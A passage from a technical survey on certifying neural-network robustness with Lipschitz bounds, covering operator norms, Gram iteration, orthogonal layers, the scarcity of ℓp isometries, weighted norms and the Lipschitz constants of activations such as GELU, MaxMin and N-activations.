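Finding a good z used to be slow. Bhaskara and Vijayaraghavan analysed an iteration, proposed by Boyd in 1974, that repeatedly replaces z by (Bᵀ(Bz)^(p−1))^(1/(p−1)). They proved a polynomial bound on its running time, but the number of steps in that bound grows roughly with the cube of the matrix size. *Approximating q→p Norms of Non-Negative Matrices in Nearly-Linear Time* (Objois and Vladu, 2025) reduced the running time for relative error ε to about the number of nonzero entries divided by pε, up to logarithmic factors. Given a guess V, its algorithm either finds a vector that B stretches by at least (1 − ε)V or establishes that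 the norm is below V. Only the second outcome supports a certificate, so V has to be raised until the algorithm returns that outcome.

### Changing norms after the first layer

Since a layer's input and output norms can differ, a certifier can also avoid the hard norms altogether. With the p→∞ norm for the first layer and the ∞→∞ norm for the rest,

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖∞ ≤ (largest ℓp* norm of a row of the first matrix) × (product of the other matrices' largest row sums) × ‖δ‖p,

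provided that no activation increases ℓ∞ distances. Every factor is exact and takes one pass over the weights. With the scores measured in ℓ∞, the certified radius is the margin divided by twice the bound.

We can compare the methods at p = 4 on the one-layer network relu(W₁x) from the previous section. At x = (1, 1), its margin is 2 and the nearest tie is at ℓ4 distance 1.

| Norm used for W₁ | Value | Factor for two scores | Certified ℓ4 radius |
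|---|---|---|---|
| 4→4, interpolated between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ (exact) | 1.68 | 1.68 | 0.71 |
| 4→4, from absolute values | 2 | 1.68 | 0.59 |
| 4→∞, from the row formula (exact) | 1.68 | 2 | 0.59 |
| 4→2 (exact) | 1.68 | 1.41 | 0.84 |

The 4→2 norm gives the best bound here, and it is easy to compute because W₁ multiplies every Euclidean length by √2. For a general matrix, computing the 4→2 norm is NP-hard, although the constant-factor methods apply to it.

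In deeper networks, large row sums loosen the mixed chain's bound. Take the matrix H of width 4096 and divide it by 64, so that its spectral norm is 1. Its row sums are then 64, while its 4→4 norm is 8. Each such layer after the first multiplies the mixed chain's bound by 64, compared with 8 for a chain that stays in ℓ4. The mixed chain is therefore a good choice mainly for networks whose training keeps row sums small. In such a network, it extends an ℓ∞ guarantee to every other p with almost no extra work, because only the first matrix needs a new calculation.

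### Computing the spectral norm from the safe side

Interpolation from ℓ2 and every ordinary ℓ2 certificate rely on the spectral norm. The power method of the previous section, also called power iteration, starts from a random vector and estimates the norm at each step by ‖Au‖₂, where u is the current vector rescaled to length 1. The estimate approaches the norm from below because no matrix stretches a unit vector by more than its norm.

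It can be hard to tell when to stop iterating. Suppose A is diagonal with entries 1 and 0.9, and the starting vector is (0.01, 1). The first estimate of the norm is 0.900, and after ten steps it is still only 0.901, though the true norm is 1. A program that stops when the estimate barely changes would stop here and overstate the certified radius by 11%. Random starting vectors make such a poor start rare in small matrices. However, small errors also compound with depth, so underestimating the norm by 1% in each of 50 layers overstates the radius by about 65%.

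Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, approach the norm from above instead. Their Gram iteration starts with G₁ = A and repeats Gₜ₊₁ = GₜᵀGₜ. After the first step, which produces AᵀA, each step squares the matrix. The singular values are squared at every step, the first included. The bound at step t is the Frobenius norm of Gₜ raised to the power 2^(1−t), which equals

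(σ₁^(2^t) + σ₂^(2^t) + …)^(1/2^t),

where σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the singular values of A. The sum includes σ₁, so the bound is never below σ₁, and as t grows the largest term dominates. For the diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9, the bounds are 1.345, 1.134, 1.046, 1.011 and 1.001. The worst case is a matrix whose singular values are all equal. At width 4096 the first bound is then 64 times too large, but after ten squarings the excess is only 0.4%.

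In an experiment by Delattre and colleagues, Gram iteration reached the reference value to numerical precision in fewer than 12 iterations, while power iteration had not converged after 2,000. However, each Gram step multiplies two matrices, which for a dense 4096-by-4096 layer takes about 2,000 times as many multiplications as a step of power iteration. Gram iteration is a natural choice for the formally verified certifier described in a later section, which is written in the language Dafny, because the certifier can stop at any step and have a valid bound. This guarantee assumes exact arithmetic, and rounding can break it.

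Gram iteration does not carry over to other p→p norms. It depends on the identity ‖AᵀA‖2→2 = (‖A‖2→2)². The important half of this comes from the inner product:

‖Ax‖₂² = ⟨x, AᵀAx⟩ ≤ ‖x‖₂ ‖AᵀAx‖₂.

For other exponents, Hölder's inequality puts the dual norm on the second factor, so the argument gives only (‖A‖p→2)² = ‖AᵀA‖p→p*. The two sides use different kinds of norm, so the step cannot be repeated. Applying the Euclidean identity ‖A‖² = ‖AᵀA‖ to p→p norms can produce false certificates. For example, W₁ᵀW₁ is twice the identity matrix, so its 4→4 norm is 2. The square root of that is 1.41, which is below W₁'s true 4→4 norm of 1.68.

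## Why distance-preserving layers are scarce outside the Euclidean norm

A certified radius is a margin divided by a Lipschitz bound, so a small bound is of little use if the margins shrink along with it. Norm-constrained networks, in which every weight matrix has induced norm at most 1, are prone to this because their layers never stretch a vector but usually shrink most directions, and the shrinkage compounds with depth. Distance-preserving layers avoid the problem. In ℓ2, the linear ones form a continuous family that gradient descent can search, but in every other ℓp norm there are only finitely many for a given width.

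### How depth erodes margins and gradients

A diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9 has spectral norm 1, so a stack of ten copies has a product bound of 1. But the stack shrinks a difference along the second coordinate to 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of its original size. If two classes differ only along that coordinate, their margin shrinks by the same factor while the bound stays at 1.

Training suffers too. Let J be a layer's Jacobian, the matrix of its partial derivatives. Backpropagation turns a gradient g at the layer's output into Jᵀg at its input, and

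‖Jᵀg‖₂ ≤ (Lipschitz constant of the layer) · ‖g‖₂.

If each layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1 in the Euclidean norm, the gradient can shrink but not grow as it passes back to the early layers. *Preventing Gradient Attenuation in Lipschitz Constrained Convolutional Networks* (Li, Haque and colleagues, 2019) calls this shrinkage gradient norm attenuation. It calls a layer with Jacobian J gradient norm preserving if ‖Jᵀg‖₂ = ‖g‖₂ for every gradient g at the layer's output. A square weight matrix W has this property exactly when it is orthogonal, meaning that WᵀW = I and all its singular values are 1. A linear layer with fewer outputs than inputs cannot preserve all distances between inputs, but it preserves the norm of every gradient if the rows of its weight matrix are orthonormal.

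Certification also benefits from gradients of length 1. With two classes, the ideal score is the signed distance to the decision boundary, positive on one side and negative on the other. Brau and colleagues point out that this function has a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. Where a 1-Lipschitz score rises more slowly, the certificate can underestimate the true distance.

*Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation* (Anil, Lucas and Grosse, 2018) considers networks whose weight matrices have spectral norm at most 1 and whose gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. It proves that every weight matrix in such a network can be replaced by one whose singular values all equal 1, without changing the function. Requiring orthogonal weights therefore doesn't rule out any of the functions these networks can compute.

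They also compared orthonormal weights with spectral normalisation, which only divides a matrix by its largest singular value. They trained three-layer 1-Lipschitz networks to score real CIFAR-10 images higher than generated ones by the largest possible average gap. Replacing spectral normalisation with orthonormal weights increased the gap from 1.62 to 2.08 with MaxMin, and from 1.12 to 1.39 with ReLU, which itself attenuates gradients.

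### Building orthogonal matrices

An ordinary gradient step on an orthogonal matrix makes it non-orthogonal. The usual solution is to train an unconstrained matrix B and compute the orthogonal weights from it. Two of the main constructions first form A = B − Bᵀ, which is skew-symmetric (Aᵀ = −A).

For a skew-symmetric matrix A, the Cayley transform is Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹. Its transpose is (I − A)⁻¹(I + A), and since these factors commute, QᵀQ = I. The transform produces exactly the orthogonal matrices that do not have −1 as an eigenvalue. *Orthogonalizing Convolutional Layers with the Cayley Transform* (Trockman and Kolter, 2021) applies it to convolutions.

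If A is skew-symmetric, its matrix exponential, exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + …, is orthogonal because its transpose, exp(−A), is also its inverse. Every orthogonal matrix with determinant 1 can be written this way. *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021) applies this to convolutions and approximates the series with a finite number of terms. Lai, Huang and colleagues point out in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) that the truncated layer may have a Lipschitz constant slightly above 1. A sound certifier therefore has to account for the truncation error.

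Lai and colleagues use a block reflector instead:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where V is an unconstrained tall matrix with k columns. W reverses every vector in the space spanned by those columns and leaves vectors perpendicular to it unchanged. The formula needs no infinite series, and the only inverse in it is that of a k-by-k matrix. But W is always symmetric, so a single block reflector covers only part of the orthogonal group.

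A 45-degree rotation of the plane shows how the constructions differ. The Cayley transform produces it from a skew-symmetric matrix A with off-diagonal entries ±0.41, and the matrix exponential produces it from one with entries ±0.79. No single block reflector can produce it, but two reflections in lines 22.5 degrees apart can. The Cayley transform cannot produce a 180-degree rotation because both its eigenvalues are −1.

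Orthogonal layers used to require a lot of computation, but Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2025) report in *Orthogonium* that their library's convolutions are only about 10% slower than unconstrained ones on ImageNet, a standard large image dataset.

### The isometries of ℓp

For a layer of width n, the family of ℓ2 isometries has dimension n(n − 1)/2, which is also the number of free entries in a skew-symmetric n-by-n matrix. At width 4096, the dimension is about 8.4 million.

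For every p other than 2, including 1 and ∞, the only linear isometries of ℓp on n coordinates are the signed permutation matrices. Each row and column of these matrices has a single nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so they can only reorder coordinates and flip signs. There are 2ⁿ · n! of them, and gradient descent cannot move from one to another without leaving the set. Johnston notes in *Isometries of the Vector p-Norms* that there is no gradual transition between p = 1 and p = 2, though one might expect one.

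A short proof for finite p appears in *Ranges of Extremal Processes and Heavy-Tailed Random Walks* (2025). Let u and v be two columns of an isometry U. They are the images of two basis vectors, so both have norm 1. Their sum and difference are the images of the sum and difference of those basis vectors, so

‖u + v‖p^p + ‖u − v‖p^p = 4 = 2‖u‖p^p + 2‖v‖p^p.

Now compare the two sides one coordinate at a time. For real numbers a and b, the expression

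|a + b|^p + |a − b|^p − 2|a|^p − 2|b|^p

is never positive if p < 2 and never negative if p > 2, and in both cases it is zero only if a or b is zero. Over all coordinates the expressions add up to zero, so each must be zero. Hence u and v are never both nonzero in the same row. That leaves n nonzero columns to share n rows without overlapping, so each column has exactly one nonzero entry, which must be ±1. At p = 2 the expression is zero for all a and b, by the parallelogram law, so the argument gives no restriction.

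By duality, the transpose of an ℓ∞ isometry is an ℓ1 isometry. The transpose is therefore a signed permutation matrix, and so is the original matrix.

The same argument applies to layers that are not square. In a network constrained in ℓ∞, gradients are measured in the ℓ1 norm. A linear layer preserves this norm for every gradient only if the absolute values in each row of its weight matrix sum to 1 and no two rows have nonzero entries in the same column. Such a layer can average separate groups of inputs, but each input can affect at most one output.

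### Ten rotations

A 45-degree rotation matrix has entries ±1/√2, so its absolute row sums are √2. Ten such layers have an ℓ∞ product bound of (√2)¹⁰ = 32. But ten 45-degree rotations equal a single 90-degree rotation, which is a signed permutation with ∞-norm 1. Dividing each layer by √2 would reduce the bound to 1, but it would also shrink the output and every margin by a factor of 32, so the certified radius is 32 times too small either way.

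R is W₁ from the earlier sections with its second column negated and every entry divided by √2, so its norm in ℓp is 2^|1/2 − 1/p|.

| p | Norm of one rotation | Product bound for ten | True norm of the composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2.5 | 1.07 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.19 | 5.66 | 1 |
| 1 or ∞ | 1.41 | 32 | 1 |

When p differs from 2, the only isometries are signed permutations, but the resulting looseness grows gradually as p moves away from 2. It also grows with width, since the row sums of an n-by-n orthogonal matrix can be as large as √n. In this example, a certifier could multiply the ten matrices before taking the norm, but that is not valid when there are activations between the layers.

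A layer can be useful without being an isometry. If every row of a weight matrix has absolute sum 1, backpropagating from any single output preserves the gradient's ℓ1 norm. The norm shrinks only when gradients from several outputs combine and entries of opposite sign cancel. Anil and colleagues prove that networks with this kind of constraint and sorting activations can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function in ℓ∞ (a later section gives the theorem). So the scarcity of isometries does not limit what these networks can represent, but it may make deep ones harder to train. Anil and colleagues found that networks were often easier to train with a constraint on the 2-norm than on the ∞-norm.

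### What contraction costs in ℓ1 and ℓ∞

Kuang and Lin (2026), in *Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞*, published in April, study the same trade-off in networks of continuous depth. Such a network defines a velocity f(x) at every point x, and an input moves along the solution of ẋ = f(x) for a fixed time. If no two solutions ever move apart, the map from input to output is 1-Lipschitz. The condition for this is that the Jacobian Df(x) has a matrix measure of at most zero at every x, where

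μp(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖p − 1)/h as h decreases to 0.

Kuang and Lin call such systems weakly infinitesimally contracting. For p = ∞, the measure is the largest value of aᵢᵢ + Σ_{j≠i} |aᵢⱼ| over the rows i. The ∞-norm differs only in using |aᵢᵢ| instead of aᵢᵢ. For p = 1, both formulas use columns instead of rows.

Their structure theorem states that, for p = 1 or ∞, a Lipschitz f is contracting if and only if

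f(x) = −γx + φ(x)

for some γ ≥ 0 and some φ with Lipschitz constant at most γ. One direction is immediate, because μp(Df) = −γ + μp(Dφ) ≤ −γ + ‖Dφ‖p ≤ 0. For the other, choose γ large enough that Df + γI never has a negative diagonal entry, and set φ(x) = f(x) + γx. The measure and the norm of Dφ are then equal, so ‖Dφ‖p = γ + μp(Df) ≤ γ.

The theorem fails in ℓ2 because of rotation. The system ẋ = Jx with J = [[0, −1], [1, 0]] rotates the plane and preserves every Euclidean distance, but φ would have to be J + γI, whose spectral norm √(1 + γ²) always exceeds γ.

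The theorem lets one train contracting systems without constraining the parameters, by computing a Lipschitz bound L for any network φ and using f(x) = −Lx + φ(x). Computing the layer norms takes O(d²) operations for width d, about as many as running the network. For ℓ2, Kuang and Lin give O(d³) for eigenvalue methods and roughly O(d^3.5) for semidefinite programs. Their two experiments are small. One fits a flow in the plane to 20 pairs of start and end points, and the other recovers the dynamics of a four-node model of opinion formation.

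They also work out which systems are lost. A 2-by-2 system ẋ = Ax with eigenvalues α ± βi rotates at rate |β| while its size changes at rate α. If A is diagonalisable, it contracts in some weighted Euclidean norm whenever α ≤ 0. Kuang and Lin prove that it contracts in a norm of the form ‖Wx‖₁ or ‖Wx‖∞, for some invertible W, if and only if

α ≤ 0 and |β| ≤ −α.

This is a cone extending 45 degrees to either side of the negative real axis. Every such system loses at least 99.8% of its amplitude in one full turn, since e^(−2π) ≈ 0.002, which rules out lightly damped oscillations. The proof uses the matrix C = WAW⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as A. If μ₁(C) ≤ 0, then |c₁₂c₂₁| ≤ c₁₁c₂₂, so the determinant α² + β² is at most 2c₁₁c₂₂. This is at most 2α² because the diagonal entries add up to 2α.

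Kuang and Lin leave open the extension to higher dimensions and other values of p. They suggest that the shortage of isometries helps explain why the theory of contraction in ℓ1 and ℓ∞ has so few concrete examples. For instance, a recent work they cite has 34 theorems and one example.

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms take less computation, which is a modest advantage for certification. It matters most during training, when the weights change at every step, whereas a certifier computes the layer norms only once after training. Orthogonal layers have ℓ2 norm 1 by construction, and the slowdown Boissin and colleagues report is small. A better reason to work in ℓ∞ is that the perturbations of interest are often ℓ∞ perturbations, and converting an ℓ2 guarantee to ℓ∞ divides the certified radius by √d.

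### Weighted and learned norms

Changing the norm from layer to layer can recover some of the loss. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, give each layer its own weighted 1-norm, Σ wᵢ|xᵢ| with positive weights. If the inputs of a matrix M have weights vⱼ and the outputs have weights wᵢ, the induced norm is the largest value of

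(1/vⱼ) Σᵢ wᵢ |mᵢⱼ|

over the columns j. In their example, the matrices are A₁ = [[4, −1], [−1, 1]] and A₂ = (1, 2), with ReLU in between. The ordinary 1-norms give a bound of 5 · 2 = 10. The first hidden unit has only half as much effect on the output as the second, so they give it weight 1/2, and the bound falls to 6.

Badings and colleagues compute the best weights in one pass from the last layer to the first. With equal weights on the outputs, the bound is the 1-norm of |Aₙ| ⋯ |A₁|, the product of the matrices with each entry replaced by its absolute value. For the ten rotations, the bound is still 32, because taking absolute values prevents positive and negative terms from cancelling.

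Their second improvement retains some of the cancellation. Since relu(x) = x/2 + |x|/2, they write the network as an average of terms in which they multiply some neighbouring matrices before taking norms. Combined with the weights, this lowers the bound in their example to 4, the true constant. For ten rotations separated by ReLUs, it gives a bound of 4.5 instead of 32.

Alternating between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 gives an even better bound for the rotations. R has norm √2 from ℓ∞ to ℓ1 and 1/√2 from ℓ1 to ℓ∞, so the ten factors cancel in pairs and the bound is 1. ReLU does not increase distances in either norm, so the bound also holds with ReLUs between the layers. The improvement is smaller for wide layers. With the 4096-by-4096 orthogonal matrix with entries ±1/64, every two alternating layers can still contribute a factor of up to 64, while a chain that switches to ℓ2 incurs a factor of 64 only once,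 however deep it is. The ∞→1 norm is also NP-hard to compute in general.

The eigenvalue cone already allows for every invertible W, so widening it takes a unit ball with more sides. The norm

max(|x₁|, |x₂|, |x₁ + x₂|/√2, |x₁ − x₂|/√2)

has a regular octagon as its unit ball, and 45-degree rotations preserve it. If the system has the form [[α, β], [−β, α]], the condition for contraction relaxes to |β| ≤ 2.41 · (−α).

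In high dimensions, adding sides is less promising. *Isometries of p-convexified combinatorial Banach spaces* (2023) restates a general result for infinite sequences: if a norm is unaffected by reordering the coordinates and does not come from an inner product, its only isometries are signed permutations. This suggests using norms that group coordinates. One option is to divide the coordinates into pairs, take the Euclidean length of each pair, and use the largest. Every rotation within a pair is then an isometry, and converting a bound to or from ℓ∞ loosens it by a factor of at most √2 at any width. To compute a sound bound on a layer's norm quickly, one can split the matrix into 2-by-2 blocks, add up the spectral norms in each row of blocks, and take the largest sum.

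A norm learned without restrictions can make the activations expansive. For example, under the norm max(|x₁ + x₂|, |x₁ − x₂|/10), the vector (1, −1) has norm 0.2, but ReLU maps it to (1, 0), which has norm 1. Weighted 1-norms, the octagonal norm and the paired norm avoid this because they depend only on the absolute values of the coordinates and never decrease when one of them grows.

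## Activation functions other than ReLU

The product bound needs a Lipschitz constant for every activation as well as every weight matrix. ReLU's constant is 1 in every ℓp norm, but its slope is zero for negative inputs, so it shrinks gradients even between orthogonal layers. If another activation replaces ReLU, the certificate is sound only if the constant assigned to that activation is at least its true constant in the chosen norm. The certificate is tight if the product of all the constants is close to the network's true constant. The network must also still train well while the bound is kept small.

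### Functions of one coordinate

Suppose an activation σ applies a function σᵢ to each coordinate i, and |σᵢ(a) − σᵢ(b)| ≤ L|a − b| for all numbers a and b. Then for finite p,

‖σ(x) − σ(y)‖p^p = Σᵢ |σᵢ(xᵢ) − σᵢ(yᵢ)|^p ≤ L^p Σᵢ |xᵢ − yᵢ|^p = L^p ‖x − y‖p^p.

If σ applies an L-Lipschitz function to each coordinate, then σ is L-Lipschitz in every ℓp norm, including ℓ∞, because each coordinate of σ(x) − σ(y) is at most L times the same coordinate of x − y in absolute value. The smallest L that holds for all the coordinate functions is also the smallest Lipschitz constant of σ, since x and y may differ only in the coordinate with the steepest function. For a differentiable function, the smallest Lipschitz constant is the supremum of its absolute slope.

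In the table, s is the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and Φ and φ are the distribution function and density of a standard normal variable.

| Activation | Slope at x | Where it is steepest | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh x | 1 − tanh² x | 0 | 1 |
| Sigmoid, s(x) | s(1 − s) | 0 | 1/4 |
| Softplus, log(1 + e^x) | s | in the limit of large x | 1 |
| GELU, x Φ(x) | Φ(x) + x φ(x) | √2 | 1.129 |
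| SiLU (or Swish), x s(x) | s + x s(1 − s) | about 2.40 | 1.100 |

GELU's slope has derivative (2 − x²) φ(x), so it peaks at x = √2, where it is about 1.129. SiLU's slope peaks where x tanh(x/2) = 2, at about 1.0998. Luo and colleagues list Lipschitz constants of 1.13 and 1.1, rounded up as a sound certificate requires. They also correct earlier work that gave the sigmoid a constant of 1 instead of 1/4. The larger value was sound, but it made the bound four times too large at every sigmoid layer, or about a trillion times too large over 20 layers.

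GELU's largest slope is about 1.129, so a certifier that treated GELU as 1-Lipschitz could overstate the radius of a 20-layer network by a factor of 1.129^20, or about 11.3. The corresponding factor for SiLU is 6.7. A chain of single GELU units with weight 1 attains the factor of 11.3 if the biases keep every pre-activation at √2. Making GELU sharper does not lower its largest slope. GELU(cx)/c approaches ReLU as c grows, but its largest slope is 1.129 for every c.

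Dividing GELU by 1.129 lowers its Lipschitz constant to 1 and removes the factor of 11.3 from the bound. However, the rescaled GELU has a slope of only 0.886 for large positive inputs, so a signal that stays in that range through 20 layers shrinks to about 9% of its size, and the margin may shrink with it. The rescaling also has to be done before training, because dividing an activation by 1.129 in a trained network and multiplying the next weight matrix by 1.129 changes neither the function nor the product bound. The sigmoid has to be scaled up instead. Multiplying it by 4 raises its Lipschitz constant to 1 and makes it equal to 2 tanh(x/2) plus a constant.

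Some functions have no finite constant at all. The slope of x² is 2x, which grows without limit, and the same is true of every other polynomial of degree two or more. Gated units, which multiply two hidden signals together, have the same problem. All of these are still Lipschitz on a bounded set. If a and b both lie between −R and R, then

|a² − b²| = |a + b| |a − b| ≤ 2R |a − b|.

A certifier can use this inequality if it has the range of every unit. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, it can compute these ranges layer by layer from the weights and biases. The resulting guarantee covers only perturbed inputs that stay within the assumed range. The bounds can also grow very quickly. For example, squaring a number between −2 and 2 five times in succession gives a function with a maximum slope of 2³⁶, or about 69 billion.

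Some functions are not Lipschitz even on a bounded domain. The square root of |x| is not Lipschitz on any interval around zero, because its slope is unbounded there, and neither is a step function on any interval around a jump. Activations rounded to a few discrete levels are step functions, so certifying them requires a different argument.

### Norms in which the proof fails

The proof for coordinatewise functions assumes that shrinking the coordinates of a vector cannot increase its norm. This holds for any norm that depends only on the coordinates' absolute values. For t between −1 and 1,

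(t v₁, v₂, …) = (1 + t)/2 · (v₁, v₂, …) + (1 − t)/2 · (−v₁, v₂, …),

and the two vectors on the right have equal norms, so by the triangle inequality the vector on the left has at most that norm. Repeating the step for the other coordinates completes the argument.

The previous section gave one learned norm under which ReLU expands distances. A slightly different example shows how the choice of activation matters. Let

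N(x) = |x₁ − x₂| + 0.1 |x₁ + x₂|.

In the norm N, the points (0, −1) and (1, 0) are 0.2 apart, since they differ by (1, 1). ReLU maps them to (0, 0) and (1, 0), which are 1.1 apart. It expands this distance by a factor of 5.5, which is its exact Lipschitz constant in N. The absolute value has a larger constant, at least 10, because it maps (1, −2) and (2, −1), which are 0.2 apart, to (1, 2) and (2, 1), which are 2 apart.

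To use ReLU soundly with such a norm, a certifier would have to find the largest expansion over all patterns of active and inactive units, and a layer of width n has 2ⁿ patterns. Kuang and Lin avoid the problem in their contracting systems. When they measure distance by ‖Wx‖p for an invertible matrix W, they write the system as

f(x) = −γx + W⁻¹φ(Wx),

where φ is a network with Lipschitz constant at most γ in the ordinary ℓp norm. The activations inside φ therefore never have to be measured in the weighted norm.

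### Sorting and reflecting

GroupSort divides the coordinates into groups and sorts each group. MaxMin uses groups of two, so (a, b) becomes (max(a, b), min(a, b)), and FullSort puts all the coordinates in one group. Anil and colleagues point out that the Jacobian of GroupSort is a permutation matrix, which preserves every ℓp norm.

GroupSort therefore never increases a distance. The straight line from x to y crosses finitely many boundaries between orderings. Between boundaries, GroupSort only rearranges coordinates, so it turns the line into a bent path of the same length, and the distance between the path's ends is at most that length. GroupSort can reduce distances. For example, MaxMin sends both (0, 1) and (1, 0) to (1, 0). Any nonlinear activation with as many outputs as inputs and Lipschitz constant 1 must reduce some distances, because a map from ℓp on n coordinates to itself that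 preserves all distances is affine.

The argument needs a norm that doesn't change when coordinates within a group are reordered. This requirement neither implies nor follows from the one for coordinatewise functions. Swapping x₁ and x₂ leaves N(x) unchanged, so MaxMin is 1-Lipschitz in N, although ReLU is not. ReLU is 1-Lipschitz in the norm |x₁| + 2|x₂|, but MaxMin can double distances in that norm by moving a change from the first coordinate to the second. A certifier that uses the weighted norms of Badings and colleagues with MaxMin must therefore give both members of each pair the same weight.

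MaxMin and FullSort are equally expressive on bounded inputs under any ℓp norm. Anil and colleagues build FullSort from repeated MaxMin layers separated by permutations, as in BubbleSort. To obtain MaxMin from FullSort, they add a different large bias to each pair so that FullSort cannot mix the pairs, then subtract the biases. FullSort can represent some functions more compactly, but they found that it was often harder to train.

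MaxMin is also closely related to the absolute value, but only in ℓ2 can either replace the other without increasing the product bound. Let M be W₁ from the earlier sections divided by √2. Multiplying (a, b) by M gives the sum and difference of a and b, both divided by √2. Taking the absolute value of the second entry and multiplying by M again gives (max(a, b), min(a, b)). In ℓ2, multiplying by M preserves distances. In ℓ1 or ℓ∞, M has norm √2, so writing MaxMin this way gives a product bound of 2, although MaxMin's Lipschitz constant is 1.

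Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, generalise MaxMin by letting training choose the line across which the activation reflects. For a unit vector v, their Householder activation is

σ(z) = z if ⟨v, z⟩ > 0, and σ(z) = z − 2⟨v, z⟩v otherwise.

The Householder activation reflects one half of the space onto the other. Its two formulas agree where ⟨v, z⟩ = 0, so it is continuous. MaxMin is the case v = (1, −1)/√2. Singla and colleagues prove that a continuous, piecewise linear activation can preserve the Euclidean norm of every gradient only by using reflections. Suppose its Jacobian changes from Q₁ to Q₂ across a hyperplane, with both matrices orthogonal. Continuity requires the orthogonal matrix Q₁ᵀQ₂ to leave every vector in the hyperplane unchanged, so it is either the identity or the reflection in that hyperplane.

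For other norms, the Lipschitz constant depends on the direction of v. In two dimensions, a reflection has the matrix [[cos θ, sin θ], [sin θ, −cos θ]], whose ∞-norm is |cos θ| + |sin θ|. This equals 1 for MaxMin, where θ is 90 degrees, but √2 at 45 degrees. Twenty layers at 45 degrees would multiply an ℓ∞ product bound by 1,024. However, Householder activations on pairs are 1-Lipschitz in the paired norm from the previous section (the largest Euclidean length of any pair) if the activation and the norm use the same pairs.

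Singla and colleagues trained convolutional networks with nearly orthogonal layers. They learned one angle θ for each pair of channels, initialized so that the activation was MaxMin. The table gives the networks' certified accuracy on CIFAR-10.

| Layers | MaxMin, radius 36/255 | Householder, radius 36/255 | MaxMin, radius 108/255 | Householder, radius 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59.2% | 60.1% | 27.1% | 27.4% |
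| 20 | 61.9% | 61.8% | 31.1% | 31.0% |
| 40 | 54.4% | 58.1% | 24.1% | 28.5% |

The learned reflections helped most in the deepest network, which still did worse than the 20-layer one. The improvement probably comes from easier training rather than greater expressiveness. A Householder activation on a pair equals a rotation, then MaxMin, then the inverse rotation, and in ℓ2 the neighbouring weight matrices can absorb the rotations. Networks with either activation can therefore represent the same functions, at least if they are fully connected.

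Both activations work with the product bound. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) points out that they are not slope-restricted, so the standard semidefinite bounds do not cover them.

### Splines and N-activations

A learned linear spline is a piecewise linear activation, applied to each coordinate, whose slopes and breakpoints change during training. Its Lipschitz constant is its largest absolute slope, including those of the two unbounded outer segments. Keeping every slope between −1 and 1 makes the spline 1-Lipschitz in every ℓp norm. In smoother splines, a curved segment can be steepest in its interior, so the slopes at the breakpoints may not bound the Lipschitz constant.

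Splines are easy to certify but awkward to train. Prach and Lampert (2023), in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations*, note that earlier researchers needed three different learning rates and additional loss terms. They propose a much smaller family with two learned breakpoints θ₁ ≤ θ₂:

- x − 2θ₁ for x ≤ θ₁
- −x for θ₁ ≤ x ≤ θ₂
- x − 2θ₂ for x ≥ θ₂

The graph of an N-activation rises, falls and rises again, like the letter N, and its slope is always 1 or −1. The activation is therefore 1-Lipschitz in every ℓp norm and preserves the ℓp norm of every gradient wherever it is differentiable, although Prach and Lampert consider only ℓ2. Setting both breakpoints, θ₁ and θ₂, to zero gives the identity. Setting θ₂ to zero and θ₁ far enough to the left gives the absolute value on any given bounded range.

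Prach and Lampert added a third segment to make the activation more expressive. With ℓ2-constrained weights, networks with N-activations can represent some functions of one variable that MaxMin networks cannot. This made little difference to certified accuracy when they compared the two activations on three image datasets with three types of 1-Lipschitz layer. At an ℓ2 radius of 36/255, N-activations did better in seven of the nine comparisons, but no difference exceeded 0.9 percentage points.

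The initial values of the N-activations affected accuracy more than the choice between N-activations and MaxMin. Prach and Lampert's standard initialisation alternates absolute values with identities, which is MaxMin up to a rotation. With one type of layer, it gave a certified accuracy of 60.7% on CIFAR-10, compared with 56.8% for random breakpoints and 51.2% when every activation started as the identity. With another type, which already contains a ReLU, starting from the identity worked equally well. Prach and Lampert also had to rescale the breakpoint parameters by a factor of ten to slow their learning, because using the same learning rate for all parameters hurt performance.

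### Saturated activations

An activation's constant records only its steepest behaviour. ReLU and the absolute value both have constant 1, but ReLU attains it on half the line and the absolute value attains it everywhere except at zero. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz verification of neural networks through training*, published in March, call an activation saturated in ℓp if the p-norm of its Jacobian equals 1 almost everywhere. They allow it to apply several functions σ₁, …, σ_K to each coordinate, so that d inputs become dK outputs. For finite p, the condition is

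|σ₁′(x)|^p + … + |σ_K′(x)|^p = 1 for almost every x.

For ℓ∞, they require every slope to be 1 or −1. This is stricter than requiring a Jacobian norm of 1, which only needs the largest absolute slope to be 1.

| Functions applied to each coordinate | Absolute slopes | Saturated in |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | 1 | every ℓp |
| N-activation | 1 | every ℓp |
| max(0, x) and max(0, −x), known as CReLU | one is 1, the other 0 | ℓp for finite p |
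| x and abs(x) | 1 and 1 | ℓ∞ |
| tanh x and x − tanh x | 1 − tanh² x and tanh² x | ℓ1 |
| (x + sin x)/2 and (x − sin x)/2 | (1 + cos x)/2 and (1 − cos x)/2 | ℓ1 |
| cos x and sin x | abs(sin x) and abs(cos x) | ℓ2 |
| tanh x, sech x and log cosh x | sech² x, sech x · abs(tanh x) and abs(tanh x) | ℓ2 |

An activation designed for one norm can be expansive in another. The pair x and |x|, for example, has constant √2 in ℓ2 and 2 in ℓ1. Kuang and colleagues at one point mistakenly print the ℓ1 pair as x and x − tanh x, whose slopes add up to as much as 2, so using a constant of 1 for that pair would be unsound.

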